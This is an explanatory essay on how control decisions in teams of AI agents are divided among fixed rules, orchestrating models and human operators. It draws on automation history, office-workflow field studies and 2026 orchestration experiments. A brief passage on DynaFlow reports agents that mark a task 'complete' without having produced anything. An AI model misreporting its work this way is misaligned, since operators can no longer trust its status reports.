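# How control over cooperating AI agents is divided between fixed rules and human operators

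## Which decisions have to be made in a team of AI agents, and who can make them

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. Most agents today run on a large language model, and software around the model lets it read files, run commands and call other programs. Developers often put several agents on one task because the task is long or because its parts can be done in parallel. Someone or something then has to decide how to divide the work, which agent does each part, what to do after a failure, and when to ask a person. These are control decisions, which are distinct from the work itself. Orchestration means making and carrying out control decisions for a team of agents, and the operator is the person responsible for the team while it runs.

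Researchers differ slightly on which decisions orchestration includes. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) uses the term to mean deciding how to break a task down, how agents should work together on each piece, and which available agents should do it. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical arrangement for open-ended tasks, in which a central agent, the orchestrator, breaks up the objective, coordinates worker agents, and may change course as results come in. *Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration for Efficient LLM Tool Use* (2026), which deals with an agent choosing among its tools, adds the decision of when to stop. A working team also has to make a few other decisions.

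### Five coding agents and one engineer

Suppose an engineer maintains a software library that converts tables of data between file formats, and thousands of other programs depend on it. She assigns five coding agents to add support for one more format. The obvious parts of the work are a shared data structure for the new format, a reader, a writer, tests and documentation. The reader and the writer both need the data structure, and the tests need all three. At the end, the new version has to go out to a public registry, from which other people's programs will download it.

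Seven control decisions come up as the agents work. Code can make each one by following a rule set before the run, a model can make it during the run, or the engineer can make it herself.

| Control decision | Code, by a rule from before the run | A model, during the run | The engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the task | A template gives every new format the same five parts | The orchestrator reads the library and proposes its own parts | She writes the list of parts |
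| Assign the parts | Agent 1 always takes the reader, agent 2 the writer | The orchestrator picks an agent for each part after seeing earlier work | She names an agent for each part |
| Order the parts | A script starts the reader and writer once the data structure exists | The orchestrator starts the documentation early because the design looks stable | She holds back the writer until she has read the reader's code |
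| Retry after a failure | Two more attempts, then a halt | The orchestrator reads the error and picks a remedy | She looks at the failure and says whether to go on |
| Judge a part finished | Every test passes | A reviewing agent compares the code with the format's specification | She reads the code and accepts it |
| Stop the run | The run ends after four hours | The orchestrator ends the run when more work seems pointless | She halts the team |
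| Approve an outside effect | The release script publishes whenever every test passes | A model reviews the release and publishes or withholds it | She publishes it herself |

*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a system in which the main agent can respond to a worker's trouble by starting a new attempt with a new worker, or by revising the running worker's instructions and continuing the same attempt. The number of new attempts is limited, so an unnecessary restart uses up one that may be needed later. If the writer agent has misread one field of the format's specification, a correction is enough, but if it has built everything on the wrong data structure, it probably makes more sense to start again, using the evidence from the failure.

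An agent can report that its part of a task is finished without having produced anything. *DynaFlow* (2026), a system in which a main agent designs workflows for other agents, guards against this in the main agent's instructions. If required subtasks have returned no results, the main agent must revise or rerun the workflow, even if the status is "complete". In one mode, the main agent may only plan, launch, monitor, revise, assess and summarise, while research, calculation and checking happen elsewhere. This separation probably makes failures easier to diagnose. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes software for running personal agents, points out that after a failure somebody has to reconstruct the whole trace of reasoning to work out whether the fault lay in the orchestrator's division of the task, a worker's execution or the handoff between them. That would be even harder if the orchestrator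 had also written much of the code.

A decision can also have more than one holder. The controller in *Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration* picks one of five actions at each step (respond, retrieve, call a tool, verify, stop), and the run ends when it picks "stop" or reaches a preset limit. The coding team could work the same way, except that the engineer could also halt it at any moment. The run would then end as soon as the controller picked "stop", the limit was reached, or the engineer stepped in. For publishing, she would instead want all three conditions to be met: the tests pass, the reviewing agent finds no fault, and she agrees. So one has to know both who takes part in a decision and whether each of them can make it alone or only block it.

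### When a decision is settled, and who settles it

The table's columns mix two separate distinctions. One is whether a decision is settled before the run begins or remains open until something has happened. The other is whether a person or a machine makes it. All four combinations occur, so the columns do not form a single scale from rigid code through flexible model to human judgement.

If the engineer wrote the rule "two more attempts, then a halt", she made that decision before the run, and the code only carries it out. If she had asked a model to write the rule, the model would have made the decision, still before the run. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* describes a similar approach, in which a language model lays out the subtasks and their dependencies as a task graph, and a separate component then matches workers to each subtask before the team starts.

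*EMMA* (2026) makes the same choices during the run. Its controller, also a language model, issues one subtask at a time. For each subtask it chooses the agent, the skills that agent receives and a summary of the earlier results it needs. Each choice depends on the results of earlier steps, so no complete plan exists in advance. *EMMA* contrasts this with search methods that fix the sequence of agents before there are any results. In both systems a machine decides who does what, but the controller in *EMMA* has more information when it decides.

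The remaining combination is a person deciding during the run. A person can adapt to events as much as any model can, as when an engineer sees the writer fail its tests for the third time and drops it from the release.

Fixed control means that rules written before the run settle the control decisions, and adaptive control means that someone or something makes them during the run, based on what has happened so far. Neither term specifies who decides. The boundary isn't perfectly sharp, since fixed code with enough conditions looks adaptive, although somebody had to foresee each condition.

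Whether control is fixed or adaptive is a separate question from whether a human exercises it, and confusing the two leads to bad arguments. For example, a test showing that adaptive control beats fixed control on some kind of task is no reason to remove the engineer, because she can adapt too. A demand for "human control" doesn't determine the design either, since she could meet it by writing careful rules in advance or by answering questions while the agents work. Rules need her attention only once, but they will also apply to cases she never thought of. If she answers questions as they come up, she can fit each answer to the case, but the team may have to wait for her.

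### The older vocabulary

Much of the language for describing who makes which decisions comes from people who built remote-controlled machines. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how a person should work with a computer to steer underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The report is best known for its list of ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the person makes all the decisions. Around the middle, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. One level up, it carries out the action unless the person stops it in time. At the top level, the computer decides, acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.

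Supervisory control, a term from the same line of work, lies between steering by hand and full automation. The person gives occasional instructions and receives information, while the computer handles the moment-to-moment control. In one underwater system of the period, the operator placed a mechanical hand on a nut and started a short program. The computer turned and pulled until the resistance fell away, then returned control to the operator. Engineers called this trading control, as distinct from sharing control, in which the person and computer work on the same task at once. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described such jobs as having "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do", which may also be how an engineer watching five AI agents experiences the work.

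The ten levels treat deciding and acting together. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing it. Each can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, independently of the others. For example, when the question is whether the new reader is finished, a script can collect the test results, a model can summarise them, the engineer can decide, and another script can merge the code. A single level for "judging a part finished" would misdescribe this arrangement. The paper also warns that automation changes the human's work as well as replacing some of it, and can create new demands for coordination. In this example, the engineer also has to read the model's summary and consider whether it is right.

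From 1994 onwards, engineers working on robots at NASA's Johnson Space Center repeatedly needed to change how much a machine did by itself, and sometimes had to steer by hand a robot that was supposed to run alone. Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues (1998), in *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, defined adjustable autonomy as the ability of an autonomous system to change its level of autonomy while it operates. They allowed a user, another system or the machine itself to make the change. They wanted this flexibility for Mars missions. A radio signal can take up to 40 minutes to travel to Mars and back, so operators on Earth cannot steer a rover for long. A crew on the planet would have more important work than driving it over dull terrain, but would want to take over, perhaps only the camera, when something interesting came into view.

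*Directing Agent Communities* (Myers and Morley, 2001) applied the idea to a team with one human supervisor. Its prototype directed simulated trucks and helicopters after a hurricane in Central America, and a coordinator agent matched waiting tasks to free agents. The agents acted on their own by default, but the supervisor could impose two kinds of requirement and change them during a session. Under a permission requirement, an agent must ask before it carries out a certain kind of action, such as abandoning a high-priority survey. Under a consultation requirement, it must let the supervisor make a certain kind of choice, such as where to put a staging base. In the coding team, "ask before publishing" would be a permission requirement, and "ask which edition of the specification to follow" a consultation requirement.

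Myers and Morley assumed that their agents had enough knowledge to do everything without help, so that human guidance only tailored the result to the supervisor's preferences. That may not be true of the coding team. If the specification is ambiguous, the engineer may be the only one who knows which reading her users rely on.

By 2003, researchers had come to define adjustable autonomy in terms of single decisions. *Adjustable Autonomy Challenges in Personal Assistant Agents* (Maheswaran, Tambe and colleagues, 2003) describes it as the strategies by which an agent selects whether it, a human user or another agent should make a decision when an action is due. Passing on one decision is called a transfer of control, and researchers have modelled mathematically when it is beneficial. Defining adjustable autonomy by single decisions is more useful for teams because nobody has to say how autonomous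 an agent is overall.

### Why one scale of autonomy does not fit a team

Recent publications have nonetheless returned to scales for classifying agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator (used narrowly here for someone who directs the agent closely), collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. One scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, ranges from a system that can do a single automated task to one that can do all tasks without oversight. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) ranks agents by the accountability that an organisation is willing to assume, starting with those that act only when a person calls on them. These scales measure different things. An agent might be able to publish a release but lack permission to do so, and its user might be unavailable.

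Suppose the coding team's orchestrator splits and assigns the work without asking, consults the engineer about the specification, and cannot publish without her approval. On Feng and colleagues' scale, she is an observer for the first decision, a consultant for the second and an approver for the third. In a second team, she splits and assigns all the work by hand, but the release script publishes whenever the tests pass. I don't think either team can be called more autonomous overall, and an average would hide the one difference that the library's users care about, which is whether a person approves each release.

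If either a person or a machine makes each of the seven decisions, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible arrangements. One arrangement is clearly more autonomous than another if the machine makes every decision that it makes in the other, and at least one more. Of the 8,128 possible pairs, 3⁷ − 2⁷ = 2,059, or about a quarter, can be ranked this way. To rank the rest, somebody has to judge how much each decision matters, and a scale alone does not show that judgement.

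*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats approval and reversibility separately. The design of the system determines whether a person must approve an action, while the action itself and the practical difficulty of rolling it back determine whether anyone can undo it. A faulty release can't be recalled once other programs have downloaded it, even if an engineer approved it. A bad retry in a private copy of the code is easy to discard, whoever ordered it.

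Scales can still be useful. An organisation deciding how much oversight to pay for needs some summary, and it could reasonably rate the whole team by its most dangerous unguarded decision. The roles that Feng and colleagues describe also work well when applied to one decision at a time. The user in their scheme can even be another AI, so the orchestrator can be the approver of a worker's code while the engineer is only an observer of both.

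Dorais and colleagues found that their rover's "level of autonomy" could refer to how complex its commands were, how many of its subsystems ran by themselves, when it would override manual control, or how long it could operate alone. A rover that follows simple commands for a year is more autonomous by duration, but less by complexity, than one that follows complex commands for a day. In a team of agents, who makes a given decision can also change. For example, a fixed rule might control the first two retries of the writer agent, with the orchestrator deciding on a third and the engineer taking over only if that one fails too.

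## What studies of office work found about procedures fixed in advance

In the 1980s, companies began to install software that fixed in advance how office staff should pass work to one another. Anthropologists, sociologists and computer scientists observed people using these systems, in a field that became known as computer-supported cooperative work. They argued for more than a decade about how far a written procedure can direct a group. Most of the control they observed was fixed, and staff had to get their work done under it.

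### The Coordinator

Terry Winograd, a computer scientist, and Fernando Flores set out a theory of office work in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), and a message program called the Coordinator put it into practice. They started from the speech act theory of the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, which holds that people do things by talking. Someone who says "you'll have it by Friday", for example, has made a promise. Winograd and Flores held that coordination at work consists largely of requests, promises and reports of completion, and that people are often unclear about what they have committed to.

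The Coordinator handled a conversation as a state machine, which is a list of the situations a process can be in, with the acts that lead from each situation to the next. Take an engineer who asks a colleague to check the specification of a file format by Friday. Slightly simplified, these are the moves open to them:

| State of the conversation | The engineer can | Her colleague can |
|---|---|---|
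| She has made a request | Withdraw it | Promise, decline or make a counter-offer |
| He has made a counter-offer | Accept it, reject it or propose other terms | Withdraw it |
| He has promised | Cancel the request | Report completion or go back on the promise |
| He has reported completion | Accept the work or send it back | Wait for her answer |

The engineer picks "request" from a menu, types her message and enters the date. The recipient is busy, so he picks "counter-offer" and enters Monday. She accepts, and the program records his promise for Monday. If the day passes without a report, it can remind them both. On Monday he reports that he has finished, but only the engineer can close the conversation. She sees that he has checked an old edition of the specification and sends the work back, which returns the conversation to the state "he has promised". The conversation ends when he reports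 again and she accepts.

To track the conversation, the program relied on the two people to label their own messages, because it did not interpret the text. Most of the later dispute was about those labels.

### Plans as resources for action

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, attacked the idea behind such systems in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). Many artificial intelligence researchers at the time assumed that people act by forming a plan and carrying it out, so a machine that knew the plan could predict and guide their actions. Suchman argued that a plan is one of the resources people use when they act, and that it does not determine what they do. She gave the example of a canoeist who, before entering rapids, might decide to keep left and pass between two rocks. Once in the current, the canoeist relies on skill and responds to the water. The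 plan still helps by getting the canoe into a good position for using that skill.

Suchman's main evidence came from a photocopier with a computer-based help system that asked users what they wanted to copy, chose a procedure for the job, and displayed its instructions one at a time. She filmed pairs of first-time users, who had to talk to each other and so revealed what they thought was going on. She then set out what the users did alongside the small part of it that the machine could detect, which included pressed buttons and opened covers but not the users' questions or puzzlement.

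When the same instruction appeared twice, users could read it as "do this again for the next page" or as "that didn't work, try again". A human helper would have noticed their confusion and explained. Users also made mistakes that the machine could not detect, because the wrong action matched a correct step in some other procedure. The machine then kept giving instructions for a situation that no longer existed.

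The study shows how a machine fails when it has a plan but can detect little else. It is weaker evidence about plans people make for themselves or procedures experienced staff follow every day.

### The exchange between Suchman and Winograd

*Do Categories Have Politics?* (Suchman, 1993), a conference paper, examined the Coordinator itself. The journal *Computer Supported Cooperative Work* reprinted it in 1994 with an answer from Winograd. The paper began with the theory of language. Researchers who study recordings of real conversation had found that a listener's responses shape what a speaker turns out to mean, even in the middle of a sentence. If so, people do not always have a finished intention to name when they send a message. The Coordinator's users still had to choose one from a list somebody else had written, and the labels left a record that others could later hold against them.

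Suchman's larger point was that a set of categories is also a means of control, so it matters who writes it. She drew on the sociologist Harvey Sacks's study of teenagers talking about cars. Adults classed them as "teenagers", but they had worked out their own elaborate categories of cars and drivers, which they enforced among themselves. Suchman saw people who reject categories imposed from outside as resisting that control. She noted that the program's designers reported most success in organisations where people were confident of their position and power. She argued that, by the designers' account, the program reproduced an existing order and did little to help people work out a new one.

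In *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, Winograd (1994) replied that Suchman had mistaken a tool for a complete theory of human behaviour. A choreographer can write down a dance in notation without supposing that the notation contains everything about the dance. His main argument was an analogy with bookkeeping. His grandfather ran a small business out of his pocket, putting money in when he sold something and taking it out when he bought something. This worked with one or two employees, but as the business grew, he needed records of what each sum was for, both for himself and for the tax authorities. If every firm or clerk kept accounts in their own way, nobody could match one set against another. Shared categories let strangers in distant offices work together, which informal understanding cannot do.

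Winograd also conceded that explicit structure had succeeded much better in managing engineering changes at a large manufacturer than in organising conversation among researchers at a telecommunications laboratory. He thought it helped where work was already regular and ran on paper forms, and that people resented it where they were used to plain email. He agreed that the people who do the work must help describe it, and that it is dangerous to believe any description captures everything that matters to them.

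After these concessions, the two disagreed mainly about who should choose general categories, and less about whether such categories are useful. Suchman (1995), in *Speech Acts and Voices*, accepted that general formulations exist and have consequences. She objected to designers and managers presenting their own interests as everyone's, and argued that an organisation has no single measure of effective coordination because its members want different things. The example of bookkeeping doesn't fully meet her objection. A standard ledger helps both parties to a sale, but its categories also determine which work is recorded as a cost and which isn't recorded at all.

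Neither Suchman nor Winograd had measured the Coordinator's effect on people's work. Suchman stated that she based her critique on the designers' published texts, and Winograd, who described where the systems had succeeded, had helped design them.

### The print shop

A year after the exchange, *Workflow From Within and Without* (Bowers, Button and Sharrock, 1995) reported on the daily use of a system of this general kind, which it calls PF2. A British printing company with more than 2,000 staff had taken over a government department's print work at three sites, one in London and two in the north of England. The contract required the company to record shop-floor work as it happened, and the department inspected reports from the system at monthly meetings. Staff entered each job in a database, and operators then used keypads near the machines to log when they started and finished each process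 and what materials they had used.

In the record, a job needed a number before anyone could log work on it. It then went through a series of processes, each ending before the next began. Each process belonged to one operator, who could have only one process open at a time.

The print staff did not work that way. Jobs arrived with little notice, and the staff tried to keep work spread evenly over people and machines. An operator would search the in-tray for a long, simple job, set it running, and scan the pages of the next few jobs while it ran. If a monthly report always had the same cover, staff printed the cover before the order came in, which they called "jumping the gun". They took over each other's machines at lunch, and could tell from a change in a machine's pitch that its paper was about to run out. At one northern site, a window separated the shop floor from the customer counter,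 and staff could pass spare work to the woman on the other side with a glance and a nod.

PF2 could not represent much of this. A job started early had no number, so the system had no record of it. The operator who scanned pages during a long run could not log the scanning, although the company wanted to bill for it separately because it took so much labour. If three people shared a big job, they had to agree which of them to record as having done it, and the other two might appear idle. An operator who took over during a colleague's lunch break had to log in as that colleague. Logging 2 copies took about as long as logging 20,000, so logging added proportionally more time to small jobs.

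Bowers and colleagues found that staff coped with PF2 in two ways. The London staff used the system as best they could, helped by its built-in shortcuts. One let them record several jobs together and divided the materials equally among them, so a job on white paper might appear to have used 0.09 sheets of blue. They had worked overtime every week since the contract began. In six months they had emptied their in-trays during the working day only once, after PF2 had been down for three days. Operators at the northern sites did not use the keypads. They wrote notes on the paper docket that travelled with each job, and one administrator typed everything into PF2 at the end of the day or the next morning. The department still got its account of the work, but nobody could use the system to follow jobs as they happened.

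PF2 disrupted the shop even though it only recorded work and did not control the presses. Some designers had hoped that a system of this kind would leave people free to organise their work. The company still had good reason to keep PF2, since the department would not pay for work it could not check. Bowers and colleagues allow that such a system may be reasonable if the bidder counts the extra labour as a cost from the start.

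### Procedures that the staff can change

Much of what the printers did beyond printing was what the sociologist Anselm Strauss called articulation work, the work of fitting many people's tasks together. It includes deciding who does what and when, and sorting things out when the arrangement fails. Orchestration is articulation work for a team of agents. PF2 gave the London printers more articulation work to do, and at the northern sites one administrator did much of the extra work.

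Kjeld Schmidt and Carla Simone proposed in 1996 that designers should support articulation work with coordination mechanisms. A coordination mechanism combines a protocol, which is an agreed set of procedures, with an artefact, such as a form or a chart, that carries the protocol and shows how far the work has got. They wanted users to be able to change the protocol permanently and also to depart from it in a single case. A print-shop system designed this way would have let an operator open a job without a number, marked as an exception, and let the staff drop the requirement for a number if the exceptions became normal.

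Schmidt had seen programmers invent such a mechanism for themselves at Foss Electric, a Danish maker of instruments for testing milk. They had worked alone or in pairs until eleven of them had to write one system of about 200,000 lines of code. They could no longer keep track of the project's state through shared offices and meetings, and they nearly abandoned its goals. So they designed a fixed procedure for handling faults, with a form for reporting each fault and rules for classifying it, correcting it and deciding who was responsible. They kept copies of the form in a binder that anyone could open.

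In *Of Maps and Scripts*, Schmidt (1997) used this case to argue that his field had understood only part of how people use procedures. Sometimes people use a procedure as a map, which they consult while deciding for themselves where to go. At other times they use it as a script, which tells them the next step so they don't have to work it out. A pilot going through a cockpit checklist is following a script, and would be wrong to improvise the order each time.

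The same procedure can serve as a script or as a map. Suchman had earlier described an accounts office where staff normally matched each purchase order with a record of delivery and an invoice, and then paid. On an ordinary day they could follow this procedure as a script. In the case she observed, the purchase order was missing. The delivery record listed eight items, but the invoices on file accounted for payment of only two, and the supplier wanted money for only two more. Two clerks eventually worked out that the lost first page of an invoice had covered the other four. The procedure had no steps for this, but they used it as a map, working out from it what a complete record should look like and so what to search for.

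### Stating only what is forbidden or required

In a conventional workflow, staff can follow only the paths the designer has drawn. From 2006 onwards, Maja Pesic and Wil van der Aalst, who worked on business process software in the Netherlands, took a different approach called declarative workflow, in which the designer lists constraints and staff may do anything that breaks none of them.

Suppose every print job needs four steps, once each: register, print, bind and invoice.

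| | Step by step | Declarative |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Register, then print, then bind, then invoice | Bind only after printing; invoice only after binding; invoice only after registering |
| Permitted orders | Register, print, bind, invoice | Register, print, bind, invoice; print, register, bind, invoice; print, bind, register, invoice |

Four steps can be done in 4! = 24 orders. The step-by-step procedure permits one of these, and the constraints permit three. Under the constraints, an operator can print a report before anyone registers it, but nobody can charge for it until it is registered.

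Pesic and van der Aalst wrote constraints in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. The rule about registration is

(¬invoice) W register

Here ¬ means "not", and W means that the left side holds until the right side happens, or forever if it never does. A constraint can also require a later step. The formula □(print → ◇register) means that whenever someone prints, someone must register at that time or later. Printing can leave this constraint unmet until someone registers, so the software lets the work continue but doesn't let anyone close the job until then. It blocks any step that would make a constraint impossible to satisfy.

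For a job this small, a flowchart with two parallel branches would permit the same three orders. Constraints have more of an advantage when people may skip, repeat or add steps, because a flowchart's designer has to foresee and draw each possibility. But constraints can combine into prohibitions that nobody wrote down. For example, invoicing can never come before printing, although no rule above mentions the two together. Constraints also don't indicate which permitted order is best, so the operators would still have to arrange the work in their in-trays themselves. Declarative rules would not have settled the argument over PF2, because the department wanted an up-to-date record of the work, and a job is missing from that record until someone registers it.

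### How far the field studies generalise

A single well-observed case can refute a general claim, and the print shop refutes the claim that a system which only records work leaves the work undisturbed. It also shows step by step how the rule of one process per operator led to scanning that nobody could bill. It can't show how often such systems do harm, or how much. The overtime in London began with the contract, which brought the company both PF2 and new work. Nobody observed a similar site without PF2, so the study can't separate the system's effect from that of the new work. The day of empty in-trays after a breakdown is suggestive, but it happened only once.

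Schmidt pointed out that much of the evidence against procedures came from small groups, or from days when something had gone wrong. An engineering firm designing solar panels constantly renegotiated its schedule, but a researcher who knew the car industry did not expect schedules to be as loose there, where far more people and parts are involved. The accounts office study describes what clerks do when a document is missing, but offers little evidence about the orders that go through without trouble. Later researchers also relied on the same few studies. *Colour, it's just a constant problem*, a study of colour printing, repeats that people rework their records to fit workflow systems, work around the systems or ignore them, and gives the print shop as its example.

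Fairly good evidence from these studies suggests that procedures help most when the work is regular, when too many people are involved to keep track of one another by talking, and when those people can change the rules. Procedures cause trouble when someone outside the work writes them for another purpose and the staff cannot change them. Even then, the printers could do steps out of order and correct the record afterwards. A fixed pipeline of language models does not allow this unless its developers provide for it. Otherwise, a case they did not foresee will go through the same steps as every other.

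## Fixed control flow compared with a model that chooses the next step

Experiments published in 2026 directly compared fixed control with adaptive control by a language model. The results depend a good deal on the kind of task and on who wrote the program.

### A pipeline written as code

In a fixed pipeline, an ordinary program works through a list of stages and calls a language model in some of them. According to *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, developers hard-code the sequence of stages, the conditions for branching, and small loops such as retries. The model does the work within its stage and does not influence the order of stages.

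For the writer agent in the engineer's coding team, the program might go like this:

1. Give the agent the format's specification and the shared data structure, and ask for code.
2. Save the code and run the tests.
3. If every test passes, go on to the documentation.
4. If a test fails, send the agent the error message and return to step 2, at most twice.
5. After a third failure, halt and tell the engineer.

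The program only checks things that need no judgement, such as whether the tests passed and how many attempts the agent has had. This stage makes at most three calls to the model, so the engineer knows roughly what it will cost. But if the tests fail because the shared data structure lacks a field, the program will send the error message twice to an agent that isn't supposed to change the data structure, and then halt.

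Agentless, a 2024 system for repairing software bugs, always locates the faulty code, then writes a repair, then checks it. The survey cites it as a case where a fixed pipeline worked better than agents that planned their own repairs, although agents were much weaker then.

A developer can try to make a pipeline more thorough by adding stages, but every case then has to go through them. *Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration for Efficient LLM Tool Use* tested this on a pipeline that searches for evidence and then answers a question. A second search for every question raised the score for matching the correct answer from 0.1625 to 0.1698 and nearly doubled the running time. Adding a verification stage instead of a second search lowered the score and also used more resources. The pipeline could not distinguish the questions that needed the extra work from those that were answerable after the first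 piece of evidence.

### A loop in which a model chooses

The alternative still needs a program, but a much shorter one:

1. Give the model the task, a record of everything so far, and a list of possible actions, such as calling a tool, calling another agent or stopping.
2. The model names one action.
3. Carry it out and add the result to the record.
4. Return to step 1, unless the model has chosen to stop or the run has reached a limit.

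ReAct is the best-known design that lets a model choose the next step, and in it the model writes out its reasoning before each action. If the writer's tests fail, a model in this loop can read the data structure, notice the missing field and ask the agent responsible to add it. It can also misread the error and spend an hour rewriting tests that were correct.

The loop costs more, partly because the model rereads the record before each choice. Providers charge for each token, or fragment of a word, that a model reads or writes. If each step adds k tokens to the record, the model reads about k · n(n + 1)/2 tokens over n steps. At 2,000 tokens per step, it reads 110,000 tokens in ten steps and 1.64 million in forty. Developers can shorten the record, and many providers charge less for text the model has just read, so the bill usually grows more slowly than the formula suggests.

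*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) calls the extra cost the "agentic tax". It compares fixed workflows with a ReAct loop that uses the same model and tools, on tasks such as planning trips and meetings. Developers can tune the loop by hand to remove some of its errors, but according to the paper, this can be slow and expensive.

The loop also makes it harder to trace a failure, because a second run from the same starting point may take a different path. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a team of agents, one invented fact or misrouted message can spread through later rounds.

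### A lead model that decides how many helpers to start

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a commercial product built around such a loop. One of Anthropic's Claude models leads the team. It reads the user's question, makes a plan and saves it to a separate memory, because the system cuts the lead agent's working text if it grows beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts helper agents that search in parallel. After reading their findings, it decides whether to start more helpers, change the plan or finish. When it finishes, the findings go through a fixed final stage, in which a separate agent matches claims to their sources.

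Early versions of Anthropic's system misjudged how much effort a question needed. They started as many as 50 helpers for simple questions and searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. Anthropic then added rules to the lead agent's instructions. A simple fact needs one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison might need two to four helpers with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research might need more than ten helpers. These rules are set before the run, but the model still classifies each question, so the rules only guide its decision about how many agents and calls to use.

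The lead agent also gave vague instructions. When it told its helpers to research "the semiconductor shortage", one looked into the 2021 shortage of chips for cars while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic found that each helper needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

On Anthropic's internal test, a team led by Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 helpers outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. The single agent also chose its own steps, so the test compares many agents with one. It doesn't show whether model-run orchestration beats fixed control flow, though it is often taken as support for it. The team probably also used far more tokens, since in Anthropic's data single agents typically use about 4 times as many as a chat and teams about 15 times as many. On a public test of finding obscure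 information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

Anthropic argues that nobody can hard-code a path for research, because each finding changes what is worth looking for next. That seems right to me for searching. Elsewhere, Anthropic relies on code, including fixed retry rules and regular checkpoints that let a run resume after an error.

### Orchestrators trained by reinforcement learning

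Anthropic improved its lead agent mainly by rewriting its instructions. In *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration*, Dang, Qian and colleagues (2025) instead trained the orchestrator of a system called Puppeteer on the results of its own choices. At each step, the orchestrator gives each available agent a probability based on the task and the state of the work, then picks one. That agent reasons or uses its tool, which changes the state of the work. The orchestrator then picks again, and one of the agents it can pick serves only to end the run.

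Training uses reinforcement learning, in which the orchestrator becomes more likely to repeat choices from runs that earned a high reward. The reward combines the quality of the answer with the cost of getting it:

R_T = r − λC_T at the last step, and R_t = γR_{t+1} − λC_t before it, where C_t = F · log(1 + t/φ)

Here r is the quality of the final answer, F is the computation a step uses, φ is the maximum number of steps, and λ sets the weight of the penalty for computation. The discount γ, set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. The logarithm increases the penalty for later steps. With a maximum of four steps, the fourth incurs about three times the penalty of the first for the same computation.

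The table gives scores for four systems that all ran on the same model, Llama-3.1-405B. AFlow searches for a good workflow in advance, then runs it as code, and MacNet passes work through a fixed network of agents.

| System | Arithmetic | Exam questions | Writing software | Writing sentences from given concepts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| MacNet | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
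| Puppeteer before training | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Puppeteer after training | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

Puppeteer's orchestrator chooses each step during the run. Before training, Puppeteer did slightly worse on average than the workflow AFlow had found in advance. After training it did better, with its largest lead in writing software from a short description, arguably the most open-ended of the four tasks. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how steps are chosen, because the systems also differ in their agents.

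Training also reduced the number of tokens in almost every setting. With large models, the orchestrator learned to end runs earlier. With small models, it kept using about as many agents but preferred ones that used fewer tokens. Scores improved much less with small models. A mixed team of them went from an average of 0.627 to 0.632, and got worse at arithmetic and software.

Results like these can depend on luck in training. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) tests whether adaptive teams carry over to new subjects. It reports three independent runs of training and testing for each setting because the same method can settle on different team structures. To show which part of a team improved, *DynaFlow* trains only its main agent and leaves every worker on the same untrained model, so any change in the score comes from the orchestration.

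### Choosing a team structure first, then steering within it

An orchestrator that may call any agent at any time has a great many sequences to choose from, most of them useless. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Coordination Adaptation via Structure-Guided Orchestration*, limit the choice before the run begins. Their system, MACA, first scores how well each agent's description fits the task and the token budget, and drops agents below a threshold. It then estimates which agents should hand work to which, using patterns learned from earlier runs that ended in correct answers. The strength of a handoff from agent i to agent j is

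p̃ᵢⱼ = pᵢⱼ · qⱼ

where pᵢⱼ is the estimated chance that the handoff belongs in a good run and qⱼ is the suitability of the receiving agent. If a handoff from the solver to the checker has a p of 0.8, but the checker suits the task only at 0.5, the strength is 0.4. During the run, a trained orchestrator picks one agent at a time. It can't use handoffs that the structure rules out, and it pays a penalty for straying far from the likely ones.

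Li and colleagues also removed each half of the system in turn. These results are for school science questions and for arithmetic with large numbers, using Llama-3.1-8B, a small model:

| Version | Science, % correct | Tokens per question | Arithmetic, % correct | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, asked once | 83.09 | 280 | 32.31 | 345 |
| MACA without the structure | 72.35 | 2,286 | 36.80 | 2,050 |
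| MACA without the trained steering | 85.53 | 2,110 | 47.96 | 1,786 |
| Complete MACA | 87.75 | 1,656 | 50.30 | 1,603 |

The structure mattered much more than the steering. On the science questions, a team with steering but no structure did worse than one model answering alone, and used eight times as many tokens. Li and colleagues interpret the results to mean that the structure protects accuracy and the steering saves tokens. The table only partly supports this, because removing the structure raised the token count even more than removing the steering did.

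MACA's headline gain of 8.42 percentage points is an average over three adaptive rivals. One of them scored only 43.83% on the science questions, about half what the underlying model scores alone, which inflates the average. MACA leads Puppeteer, the closest rival, by 2.1 points across six tests and uses about 47% fewer tokens. That is still a good result, although Li and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are fairly structured and that part of the effect may come from carefully written agent descriptions.

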